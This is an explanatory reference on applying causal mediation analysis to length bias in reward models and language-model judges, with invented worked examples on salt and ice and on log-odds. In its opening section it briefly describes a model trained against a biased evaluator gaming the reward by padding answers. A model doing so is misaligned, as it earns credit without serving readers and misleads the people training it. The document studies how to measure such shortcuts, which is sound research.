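# Separating valid from spurious causal paths in learned evaluators with mediation analysis

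## Learned evaluators and the two routes from length to score

A learned evaluator is a trained model that scores or compares written responses. Developers of language models use two kinds. A reward model gives each response a number, mostly for training. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model prompted to grade or compare responses, mostly for benchmarks. Both tend to score longer responses higher, which researchers usually call length bias or verbosity bias.

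Length can affect judged quality (the score or preference the evaluator gives, as distinct from how good the response is) along two routes. On the valid route, a longer answer scores higher because it has more content, meaning relevant and correct information. Longer answers often do have more content, and an evaluator should give credit for it. On the shortcut, extra length raises the score while the content stays the same. Calling the whole effect of length "bias" would therefore wrongly include the valid route. Mediation analysis, a branch of causal statistics, splits an effect into the parts that different routes carry.

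If an evaluator has a shortcut from length to score, a model trained against it can raise its score by padding answers with words that add no content. But removing every effect of length makes the evaluator undervalue fuller answers.

### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

A reward model takes a prompt and one response and returns a single number, the score. In the standard design, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers start from a language model and add a small linear layer that computes the score from the model's internal state at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labeled with the one a person preferred. Because people supply choices rather than scores, training needs a rule that relates scores to choices.

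That rule is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Equal scores give each response a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. For each training pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the person's actual choice, so training raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's.

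Only the difference a − b enters the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Reward models also differ in how widely they spread their scores. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran five reward models on the benchmark RewardBench2. The average gap between the better and the worse responses was 10.68 for one model and 2.81 for another, although their accuracies were not far apart (85.4% and 79.8%). This difference in spread does not affect ranking, because a reward model only needs to get the order right, as Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. It does matter when comparing length effects, because an effect of half a unit of reward per hundred words is hard to interpret without knowing how many units separate a good answer from a bad one.

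A shortcut could also come from the training data, where longer responses are over-represented among the ones people chose (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026). Length alone therefore predicts the label to some degree, so a model can lower its loss a little by tracking word count without tracking meaning.

### Judges and win rates

A judge takes in text and returns text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual setups. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it receives one answer and returns a score. Either setup can include a reference solution, which helps with mathematics. Verdicts can depend on which answer comes first, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only when the two verdicts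 agreed.

The same problem appears in their pairwise prompt, which lists depth and "level of detail" among the things to consider and, a few lines later, instructs the judge not to let length influence the evaluation. A judge following both instructions would have to reward detail while ignoring the length it adds.

Benchmarks usually report a judge's verdicts as a win rate. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) define this generally as the probability that a response from the model under test is preferred to one from a rival, averaged over prompts and both models' responses. They also proved that a measure which respects both the preferences and how often each model produces each response must be a win rate, or a variant that applies an increasing function to each probability before averaging. If that function is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry formula holds,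 the variant equals the difference between the two models' average rewards. A reward model's average score and a judge's win rate are therefore closely related, and both can serve as the outcome in an analysis of length.

When a shortcut adds a fixed amount to a reward, its effect on the win rate depends on how far apart the two responses already are. If padding adds 0.5 to the reward of one of two evenly matched responses, that response's probability of winning rises from 50% to 62%. If the padded response already leads by 3, the probability rises only from 95% to 97%. A shortcut can therefore be hard to detect in win rates against a weak rival, even when it would be clear against an equal one.

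### One question, three answers

One example is the question "How do road crews clear ice with salt?" with three possible answers. The example, its scores and the calculations from them are invented for illustration.

The short answer has 20 words: "Salt dissolves in the film of water on the ice and lowers the water's freezing point, so the ice melts." Its content counts as two points, that the salt dissolves and that it lowers the freezing point.

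The padded answer adds an opening sentence ("That is a great question, and many people wonder about it every winter.") and a closing sentence ("In short, salt makes the ice melt."). It is 40 words long and contains the same two points.

The elaborated answer keeps the short one and adds, "Below about −10°C ordinary salt works too slowly to help, so crews switch to calcium chloride, which melts colder ice." It also has 40 words but makes four points. Elaboration, unlike padding, adds content along with words.

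Three hypothetical evaluators score the answers. The content-only evaluator awards 0.5 per point of content. The length-only evaluator awards 0.05 per word. The mixed evaluator uses half of each rate, awarding 0.25 per point of content and 0.025 per word.

| Answer | Words | Points of content | Content-only score | Length-only score | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
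| Padded | 40 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Elaborated | 40 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Suppose an auditor has only short and elaborated answers. All three evaluators give 1.0 to every short answer and 2.0 to every elaborated one. Length and score correlate perfectly for each evaluator, and no statistic computed from those scores can distinguish the faultless evaluator from the one that counts words.

Including some padded answers in the collection only partly separates the evaluators by their correlation between length and score. With 50 short answers, 10 padded and 40 elaborated, the correlation is 1.00 for the length-only evaluator, 0.95 for the mixed one and 0.82 for the content-only one. The content-only evaluator uses no shortcut, but its correlation is still high because most of the long answers in the collection deserve their scores.

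The evaluators can be told apart by comparing answers that match in either content or length. The padded answer has the same content as the short one, but its score is higher by 0, 1.0 and 0.5 for the content-only, length-only and mixed evaluators, respectively. The elaborated answer has the same length as the padded one, and its score is higher by 1.0, 0 and 0.5. *Penalizing Length* (2025) applies the same separation to learned metrics of translation quality, with one test that accumulates correct content and another that varies verbosity while content and quality stay fixed.

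Simple bias scores that skip this step have the same problem as correlations. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges for questions about images, measures length bias as the judge's rate of agreement with the reference labels when the better answer is longer, minus that rate when the better answer is shorter. It also notes that more informative answers are usually longer. A judge that gives more weight to information than the labelers did would therefore get a positive bias score even if it had no preference for length itself.

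### Arrows, interventions and counterfactuals

Causal diagrams show the two routes explicitly. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second even when every other variable in the diagram is held fixed.

```
length ──> content ──> judged quality
length ──────────────> judged quality
```

The upper line is the valid route from length to score. A writer with 40 words can make more points than a writer with 20, and those points raise the score. Content is a mediator, a variable on a causal path between a cause and an outcome. The lower line is the shortcut, which runs from length to score without passing through content.

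Even when length affects score by neither route, the two can correlate if a third variable, called a confounder, affects both. Model skill can be a confounder, since a stronger model may write longer answers and also make fewer mistakes. The question can be one too, since some questions call for long answers and also happen to have answers that score high.

An intervention sets a variable's value instead of observing it. Selecting responses that happen to be 40 words long is observation, whereas telling the same model to answer the same question in 40 words is an intervention. The intervention rules out the writer's skill as an explanation for a link between length and score, because skill no longer determines the length.

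Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) report something close to this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each model with a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The baseline against itself scores 50% by construction. When the researchers told the same model to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate rose to 64.3%, and when they told it to be concise it fell to 22.9%. The model's underlying ability was the same throughout, so the swing of 41 percentage points comes from the instruction. It still does not reveal the route. A model asked for detail may well supply some, and the concise version may have dropped things the reader wanted. (Their remedy was the length-controlled win rate, in which a regression predicts the result for responses of equal length.)

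A counterfactual question is about a particular case, such as what this padded answer, which scored 2.0, would have scored with the same content in 20 words. For the length-only evaluator, the table shows that the score would have been 1.0. For a real response, we can find out only by writing the shorter version and scoring it, and even then the rewriting may have changed the content.

Papers give length different causal labels. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, draw it as a confounder that interferes with learning what people want. Dubois and colleagues treat it mainly as a mediator, because they study the effect of which model wrote the response, and length lies between the model and the verdict. When length is the cause under study, as in the diagram above, content is the mediator. The labels depend on the question, so two papers can use them differently without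 disagreeing about any fact.

### Early reports of length bias

Human labelers also preferred longer summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), within the task's limit of 24 to 48 tokens, so the trained models wrote longer summaries than the human-written references. The paper calls length a confounding factor but grants that a longer or a shorter summary might be better depending on how much one values coverage over brevity. It corrected for length by fitting a regression to the human choices and then setting the length difference to zero. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) instead changed the labelers' task, asking them to imagine that each summary had a budget equal to its own length and to report which one used its budget better. Length then had no significant effect on judged quality in that project.

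The early evidence on reward models was mostly correlational. Shen and colleagues plotted reward against length for 4,000 responses, found a strong correlation, and took it to contradict what people want. The correlation alone does not support that conclusion, for the reason the salt example gives. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 between reward and length across three datasets. They went further by sorting responses into bins 20 tokens wide and measuring how much of the reward gained in training remained among responses of similar length. The share was 2% on WebGPT, a set of long-form questions and answers, and 53% on a set of technical questions from Stack Exchange.

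The 2% is striking, but binning by length holds length fixed and lets content vary. The other 98% went with longer responses and could have come through either route. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may be legitimate to optimize, since longer responses may contain more information.

Their most troubling result for the use of reward models came from training without one, using a reward that depended only on closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of simulated comparisons, against 58% for ordinary training. On the other two datasets, the length-only reward came out one percentage point ahead of ordinary training. The simulated annotators were language models and may have had a length bias themselves. Training with the length-only reward also changed more than length, since on WebGPT the resulting model beat the policy of sampling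 eight responses and keeping the longest, although its responses were shorter.

Zheng and colleagues came closest to isolating the shortcut. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased items before the originals. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded version better in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%, or two of the 23. The sample is small and the padding crude, but because the content hardly changed, a preference for the longer version is hard to attribute to the valid route.

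Not all newer evaluators favor longer answers as older ones did. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was an expansion of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should have called a tie. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude result is a difference of six pairs and could be due to chance. One of the paper's summary claims, that all the judges leaned toward brevity, contradicts its results. On 25 further pairs where the shorter answer was truncated, each of the five judges favored the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

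*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, still found a preference for longer responses. When human annotators called a comparison a tie and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer response 68.7% of the time. A human tie is weaker evidence of equal content than a deliberate rewrite, because annotators can rate two answers as equally good even when they say different things.

A reward model's scores can correlate positively with length even when lengthening an answer lowers its score. Fein and colleagues had a language model rewrite correct solutions to school mathematics problems at greater length, from 171 words on average to 477, and checked how often each reward model scored the correct solution above an incorrect one. For an older reward model, the rate rose from 49.5% to 83.7%. For four newer ones, whose developers had worked to remove length bias, it fell, in the worst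 case from 81.2% to 56.2%. On RewardBench2, however, the rewards of these four models still correlated positively with length, at 0.27 to 0.47. The correlations alone would suggest that all four favor long answers. The two measurements use different sets of prompts, which may explain some of the contrast. The rewrites were also not pure padding, since the instruction asked for more explanation and context as well as more words.

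## Choosing the causal diagram and the paths that count as valid

In the salt example, a writer with more words could make more points, so the arrow ran from length to content. For other responses, the arrow runs from content to length, or a third variable affects both. "The effect of length" means something different in each case, so an analyst has to choose a diagram before measuring it.

### Length changes content

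In the salt example's diagram, length affects judged quality both directly and through content. This diagram fits when someone sets the length of a response from outside, with a word limit or an instruction about detail. The effect of length is then how much the score changes when the limit or instruction changes, and it includes both the valid path through content and the direct shortcut.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) contains an experiment of this kind. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise, default or detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. Between the concise and the detailed prompt, the median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters for DeepSeek and from about 820 to 2,500 for Qwen, and both models' scores rose with length. The researchers attribute the slope of score against length to the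 instruction's combined effect on length and content. They also use this slope to adjust the scores of all ten models in the benchmark, but only as a sensitivity analysis. This caution is justified because subtracting the whole slope would also remove credit for any clinical content that the detailed answers added.

A request for detail could improve an answer's content without making it longer, so a bare word limit matches the diagram more closely.

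### Content changes length

```
content ──> length ──> judged quality
content ─────────────> judged quality
```

A writer with no length limit usually first decides what to say, and that determines the length. A question with five relevant facts gets a longer answer than a question with one. In this diagram, content causes both length and score, so it is a confounder. Stretching an answer adds no content, so length affects the score only through the shortcut. Content still accounts for the deserved part of the correlation between length and score, but changing the length would not produce that part.

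An evaluator can learn a shortcut even if the people who supplied the preferences didn't use one. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows this in a simulation. A hidden variable raises both content and length, but the simulated human preference depends only on content: it equals twice the content plus noise. The reward model receives the exact length but only a noisy measurement of content. Because length helps predict content, the model learns to reward length.

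A simplified version with invented numbers shows the size of the problem. Suppose length equals content plus random variation, the measurement equals content plus random error, and content, variation and error each have a variance of 1. The best linear prediction of the preference then gives the measurement and length a weight of 2/3 each. One unit of padding raises the reward by 2/3, although the preference has not changed.

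*CoLD* (2025) uses a similar diagram for reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. The step determines both its length and its correctness, and no arrow connects the two, although *CoLD* allows that they may be confounded. The valid path runs from the step through correctness to the reward, and the spurious path runs through length. Because length has no valid path to the reward, *CoLD* aims for a reward that stays the same when length changes but correctness does not.

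Most reported slopes of score on length come from responses whose writers chose the length. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of language-model judges in medicine, responses twice as long scored 0.59 higher on the rubric for one set of questions and 1.23 higher for another set, which used six-turn conversations. The study compared responses to the same question scored by the same judge, and accounted for which model wrote each response. Question difficulty and model skill therefore don't explain the slopes, but content still could, because a model probably writes more when it has more to say.

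Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, leave open the causal direction between content and length, writing that the two "may interact, affecting each other". The shortcut is the same quantity whether content affects length or length affects content, but the direction matters for everything else.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that length and content have a correlation of 0.8. Measured in standard deviations, the score equals 0.5 times content plus 0.1 times length. A regression of score on length alone gives a slope of 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. If length changes content, one standard deviation of extra length raises the score by 0.5, and 0.4 of that is deserved because it comes through content. If content changes length, the same extra length raises the score by only 0.1, and the other 0.4 is confounding. With normally distributed variables,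 both diagrams produce the same data, so no statistic from the collected responses can distinguish them. An auditor could distinguish them with an experiment, by imposing different word limits and counting the points in the answers.

### The answering model changes both

On a leaderboard, the cause of interest is the identity of the model that wrote the answer. It reaches the score by four paths:

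```
model ──> content ─────────────> judged quality
model ──> length ──> content ──> judged quality
model ──> length ──────────────> judged quality
model ──> other traits ────────> judged quality
```

One model may score higher than another for several reasons. It may know more and make more points in the same space. It may write longer answers, which can raise its score by fitting in more points or through length alone. It may also have a warmer tone or tidier formatting that raises the judge's score. "The effect of length" now means the part of one model's advantage over another that passes through length, whether or not the extra length adds content.

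The length-controlled win rate belongs to this diagram because its regression, as *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, includes the model's identity, the instruction, and the difference in length. The benchmark Arena-Hard-v2 similarly fits model effects and relative length together in one Bradley-Terry model, according to *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026).

If every model had to write at the baseline's length, both paths through length would be blocked, including the one in which a longer answer scores higher because it contains more content. The path through tone would stay open. Blocking only the shortcut from length directly to the score is harder, because length would have to keep its actual value for its effect on content but take the baseline's value for its direct effect on the score. Statisticians call a variable in this position a recanting witness.

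### What the Berkeley admissions figures could not settle

Experiments can show which arrows exist and how strong they are, but whether the credit along an arrow is deserved is a different kind of question. Researchers on fairness in machine learning faced this question well before anyone asked it about length, and their standard example is about admissions.

The University of California, Berkeley, had 12,763 applicants for graduate study in the fall of 1973. It admitted 44.2% of the men and 34.6% of the women. However, the rates for men and women did not differ significantly within individual departments. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. The statistician Peter Bickel and colleagues concluded in 1975 that the admissions committees showed no pattern of discrimination.

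The diagram has the same shape as the one in which length changes content. Sex affects admission both directly and through the choice of department. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (Chiappa and Isaac, 2019) regards the direct path as certainly unfair but argues that the path through department could be fair or unfair. It could be fair if the question is what the college is responsible for. It could be unfair if society had discouraged women from applying to other departments, and it would be unfair if the college had lowered admission rates in the departments that women preferred. The admission figures could be the same in all these cases. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) points out that Bickel and colleagues themselves wrote that socialization and education steered women toward crowded and poorly funded fields.

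William Kruskal, another statistician, pointed out that comparing men and women within departments can misstate the size of the direct effect if something unrecorded, such as state of residence, influences both the choice of department and the decision. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the six largest departments, allowing for any such hidden cause. It found the question "undecidable" because the figures were compatible both with a direct effect of sex and with none. An auditor who compares responses with equal content has the same problem if, for example, clarity of thought affects both how many points a writer makes and how well the answer reads.

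Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, proved a more general limit. They call a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Department choice might be one example. Even if an analyst has already decided which variables are resolving, no criterion that uses only the joint distribution of the data can determine in general whether the best possible predictor depends on the attribute through a path with no resolving variable. The proof uses two causal structures that produce the same distribution, but the best predictor depends on the attribute through such a path in only one of them.

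Auditors of learned evaluators can rewrite a response and score it again, whereas the Berkeley statisticians could not assign an applicant a different sex. Editing can therefore get around the theorem, but it cannot show which variables should count as resolving.

### Defining a permitted path

The fairness literature requires the analyst to list which paths are allowed. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) define discrimination as an effect of the sensitive attribute along disallowed paths, and the choice of those paths depends on the domain. Their example is a physical fitness test on which men and women score differently. The path from gender through the test result to the hiring decision may be acceptable for a construction job but not for an accounting job, even if the two data sets are identical.

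*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) applies the idea to single decisions. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same with a different value of the sensitive attribute along the unfair paths only. The older notion of counterfactual fairness changes the attribute along every path. Applied to length, the older notion would require an evaluator's score to stay the same when the word limit changes, even if the content changes too. Such an evaluator would score the salt answer with four points no higher than the one with two, while the path-specific version would let the extra points count.

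Content is the resolving variable for length, but responses have features that are hard to classify. Longer answers tend to have more headings, lists and worked examples, which some readers find helpful. Kilbertus and colleagues describe two default attitudes. A skeptic treats every path as suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable, while someone with what they call the benevolent viewpoint accepts every path unless it passes through a named suspect. A skeptical auditor would count credit for headings as part of the shortcut, while a benevolent one might object only to repetition and filler. Defining the shortcut as everything that bypasses content is the skeptical choice, and it will overstate the problem wherever layout helps readers. With a causal diagram, two auditors who disagree about headings can see that they disagree about one arrow. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020),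 in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, count it as an advantage of causal diagrams that they expose such value judgments.

### How strong a permitted effect should be

These definitions require an effect of zero along forbidden paths and set no size for the effect along permitted ones. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, add the missing requirement. They start from business necessity, a doctrine in US discrimination law under which an employer may use a characteristic that correlates with a protected attribute if it is relevant to the job. For each causal path, someone decides whether it falls under business necessity. If it does not, the attribute must have no effect on the prediction along that path. If it does, then

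effect of the attribute on the prediction = effect of the attribute on the real outcome

with both effects measured along the same path. A predictor may respond to the attribute through that path exactly as strongly as reality does.

Their worked example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending. They split the gap between white and non-white defendants into three parts. In their scenario, a court permits only the part that comes from differences in age and sex.

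| Part of the gap | In predictions | In actual reoffending | Court's label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of race | 6.0 points | about 0 | not permitted, must be 0 | fails |
| Through prior offenses, juvenile offenses and type of charge | 7.7 points | 5.1 points | not permitted, must be 0 | fails |
| Through age and sex | 3.8 points | 3.2 points | permitted, must match | passes, difference not significant |

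If the court had permitted the part that runs through criminal record, the target for it would have been 5.1 points instead of 0, with no change in the data.

Plečko and Bareinboim wrote about people and protected attributes. The transfer of their test to learned evaluators is this reference's own. Length takes the place of the attribute, judged quality the place of the prediction, and actual quality the place of the real outcome. The requirement for the valid route becomes

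effect of length on judged quality through content = effect of length on actual quality through content

For the salt answers, suppose each point is worth 0.5 to the reader and words alone are worth nothing. The elaborated answer is then better than the short one by 1.0, all of it through content. The mixed evaluator also scores it 1.0 higher, so its total response to length looks perfect. But only 0.5 of that increase comes through content, and the other 0.5 is credit for words. The evaluator gives too little credit for content and too much for words, and these errors cancel for this answer but would not for the padded one.

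Now suppose that a developer removes the evaluator's shortcut, so that it no longer gives credit for words. The evaluator would pass any test that checks only for a shortcut, even though it still gives two additional points half the credit they deserve. An evaluator that gave every response the same score would also pass such a test, but both evaluators would fail the matching test.

Some evidence suggests that real corrections have this problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites results in which two debiasing methods made rewards less correlated with length but also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer response. The methods could have removed credit for content, or the annotators could have liked length for its own sake, since human preferences are an imperfect measure of quality.

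The test needs judged and actual quality on the same scale, but reward models differ in how widely they spread their scores. Choice probabilities are one way to provide a common scale. The elaborated and padded salt answers have equal length, so a preference between them reflects only content. If careful readers chose the elaborated answer 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula would put its lead at 1.0. The mixed evaluator gives it a lead of 0.5, which corresponds to choosing it 62% of the time.

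A judge that must pick a winner also discards the margin, which can turn a small gap into a large one. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give the example of a company that had hired 49% of women and 51% of men. An automated system that hires anyone whose predicted chance is at least one half would then hire every man and no woman, so a gap of 2 points becomes a gap of 100. They distinguish two versions of business necessity. Under the weak version, the score must match reality, and rounding it to a decision may not add to the gap along the path. Under the strong version, the rounding may add any amount.

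If readers prefer the fuller of two answers 51% of the time, a judge that always picks it amplifies a small deserved advantage in the same way. The weak version seems the right one for benchmarks, because people read a win rate as a measure of how much better one model is.

### When the task or the reader changes the target

The clinical benchmark scores answers against a rubric, and its paper notes that a longer response has more chances to meet the criteria. If the task is to cover everything a clinician should consider, the rubric is meant to credit the additional items, and the path from length through content is valid by definition. Padding should still earn nothing. But a rubric that only counts the criteria met would also reward an answer that lists a dozen diagnoses to include the right one. That credit fits the rubric's definition of quality but probably not a clinician's, so an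 auditor has to state which definition the evaluator should match.

When a question is simple, the additional information may not count as content. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) describes a case in which GPT-4 preferred a redundant answer, and attributes this to the extra information that came with greater length, although the question was too simple to warrant it. Content means relevant information, and relevance depends on who is asking. The sentence about calcium chloride is worth two points to someone who manages a road crew, but it is closer to padding for a child who wants to know why the ice melts.

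A request for brevity changes the other path. If a user asks for 50 words and gets 200, the answer is worse even if it contains the points the user wanted. The extra length now lowers quality with content held fixed, so an evaluator should lower its score too. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many queries leave the expected length ill-defined, and that evaluating models with explicit length instructions removes the ambiguity. Without such an instruction, a judge has to guess how long an answer the user wanted.

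A reader with little time has a similar unstated preference. Suppose each word lowers quality by 0.01 for this reader and each point is still worth 0.5. Compared with the short salt answer, the padded one is now worse by 0.2 and the elaborated one is better by 0.8. The content-only evaluator, which made no errors for a patient reader, scores the padded answer 0.2 too high. If each word lowers quality by 0.05 instead, the two additional points no longer outweigh the added length.

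Kim and colleagues call it "implausible" for a model to prefer the shorter of two responses with the same content, but for this reader that preference is correct.

Zero is therefore only one possible target for the path that bypasses content. A more general rule, also an extension made here, is that the effect of additional words on the score should match their effect on actual quality for the reader in question. Any excess is the shortcut. Fairness researchers need a separate rule requiring zero effect because the real outcome can itself reflect past injustice, as the reoffending figures may. If actual quality means what the reader would want on reflection, one matching rule can cover both paths.

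A reward model takes only a prompt and a response as input. Unless the prompt indicates how much the reader's time is worth, the model can at best match an average over the people who might have asked.

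## Total, direct, indirect and path-specific effects, with a worked example

An auditor needs to measure the credit along a path to check whether it is the right size. Statisticians define several such measures, each of which is a difference between two scores. Sometimes one of those scores is for a hypothetical response.

### The example and its notation

In an invented example, a judge compares a response with a fixed rival response. The outcome is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the judge prefers the response to the rival. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, the log-odds equal the difference between the two responses' scores. The judge is equally likely to prefer the original response or the rival, so the log-odds start at 0.

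The writer makes one more point for every extra 100 words. The judge's log-odds rise by 0.4 for each extra point and by 0.2 for each extra 100 words:

log-odds = 0.4 × extra points + 0.2 × extra hundreds of words

In potential-outcome notation, let x be the extra length in hundreds of words, M the extra points and Y the log-odds. The analyst sets the values in parentheses.

- M(x) is the content the writer would produce at length x. Here M(0) = 0 and M(2) = 2.
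- Y(x, m) is the log-odds with length set to x and content set to m, even if the writer would never have produced that combination.
- Y(x) is the log-odds when the analyst sets only the length and lets content follow, so Y(x) = Y(x, M(x)).

The total effect is the change in the outcome when the cause changes and everything downstream responds. For 200 extra words,

total effect = Y(2) − Y(0) = 1.2

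The judge would now prefer the response 77% of the time instead of 50%. In a real dataset, each response has its own M and Y, and each effect below is the average of such differences over all responses.

### Setting content to a chosen value

To measure the shortcut, the analyst has to stop content from responding to length. The simplest way is to set content to the same value m for every response. The result is the controlled direct effect:

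CDE(m) = Y(2, m) − Y(0, m)

In the example it is 0.4 for every m, because 100 words add 0.2 however many points the response makes.

The valid route has no equivalent of the controlled direct effect. As Judea Pearl explained in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), holding a mediator fixed blocks the paths that run through it, but the direct arrow from cause to outcome has no mediator to hold fixed. Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect gives 0.8, which is correct for this judge, but the method fails for judges that give the same point more credit in a longer response.

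### Letting content keep its natural value

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, instead let the mediator keep the value it would have had under one level of the cause while the outcome responds to the other level. For instance, Y(2, M(0)) is the log-odds for a response with 200 extra words and the content that the writer would have produced without them. Correa, Lee and Bareinboim (2021), in *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*, call this a nested counterfactual because one hypothetical, M(0), is inside another. Their example is a person's risk of heart disease without exercise but with the cholesterol level that exercise would have produced.

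The natural direct effect changes the length and leaves content as it would have been. The natural indirect effect changes the content and leaves the length:

natural direct effect = Y(2, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

natural indirect effect = Y(0, M(2)) − Y(0, M(0))

Both can be read from four versions of the response.

| Version | Notation | Extra words | Extra points | Log-odds | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
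| Original | Y(0, M(0)) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Padded | Y(2, M(0)) | 200 | 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Condensed | Y(0, M(2)) | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 69% |
| Elaborated | Y(2, M(2)) | 200 | 2 | 1.2 | 77% |

The effect through the shortcut is 0.4, the difference in score between the padded version and the original. The effect through the valid route is 0.8, the difference in score between the condensed version and the original. The condensed version makes the two additional points without using more words. A real writer might find that impossible, but the definition only requires a score from the judge for such a version.

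Path analysis, which dates from the 1920s, gives the same figures by multiplying the coefficients along each path. The effect along the valid path is 2 hundreds of words × 1 point per hundred × 0.4 per point, or 0.8. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) notes that controlled and natural direct effects are equivalent in linear models, so the earlier literature had no reason to distinguish them. Pearl later adopted Robins and Greenland's definition of the "pure" direct effect and renamed it "natural". According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018), Pearl's name emphasizes that the mediator varies between individuals as it naturally would, instead of taking one preset value.

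Pearl used an aspirin example to show that the natural and controlled direct effects can differ. A drug causes headaches, so a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug. The drug works only in combination with aspirin. Its natural direct effect is zero, because without the drug the patient would have taken no aspirin. Its controlled direct effect is positive when the patient's aspirin use is held fixed at taking it.

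The natural and controlled direct effects could also differ for a judge that rewards length only in answers containing a worked example, if the writer includes an example only when there is room. Padding the writer's short answers would not raise their scores, so the natural direct effect would be zero. If every answer had to contain a worked example, extra length would raise the score, so the controlled direct effect would be positive. The natural effect is relevant for predicting how padding would change the scores of answers a model now writes, and the controlled effect for a test set whose answers all have the same content by design.

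The natural direct effect also corresponds to a US court's test for employment discrimination, which Pearl quotes. The test is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same.

### Log-odds and win rates

The two effects add up to the total in log-odds but not in win rates. Padding alone raises the win probability by 10 percentage points and condensed content alone raises it by 19, but the elaborated version, which has both, gains 27 rather than 29. Each addition raises the win rate less when the other has already put the response ahead. On the odds scale, padding multiplies the odds of winning by 1.49 and content by 2.23, so together they multiply the odds by 3.32. In a 2009 paper, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele pointed out that two causes can interact on one scale and not on another, as they do here.

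Averaging win rates over prompts can also understate an effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the response starts with log-odds of −2 on half the prompts and +2 on the other half, so it wins 50% of the time overall. Padding then adds 0.4 to the log-odds on every prompt. The average win rate rises only to 54.2%, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.17. An auditor who averages the win rates before converting them to log-odds would therefore report less than half of padding's actual effect on the judge. To recover the 0.4, the auditor has to convert each prompt's win probability to log-odds before averaging.

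### When a point earns more in a longer response

A judge might also give more credit for a point when the response is longer. An additional term represents this interaction:

log-odds = 0.4 × extra points + 0.2 × extra hundreds of words + 0.1 × extra points × extra hundreds of words

The new term is zero if either the extra points or the extra words are zero, so the log-odds stay at 0.4 for the padded version and 0.8 for the condensed version. The elaborated version's log-odds rise from 1.2 to 1.6, a win probability of 83%.

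The effect of the shortcut now depends on the response's content. Adding 200 words raises the log-odds by 0.4 at the original content, but by 0.8 (from 0.8 to 1.6) when the response already makes the two additional points. The effect of the valid route likewise depends on length, since the additional points raise the log-odds by 0.8 in a response of the original length and by 1.2 in one that is already long.

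| Order of changes | Shortcut | Valid route | Total | Valid share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, then content | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 75% |
| Content, then length | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 50% |

Both rows are correct. They differ in whether the path from the original to the elaborated version goes through the padded version or the condensed one. An auditor who pads short responses would find a shortcut of 0.4, while one who condenses long responses without losing any points would find 0.8, even if both edited perfectly and the judge never varied.

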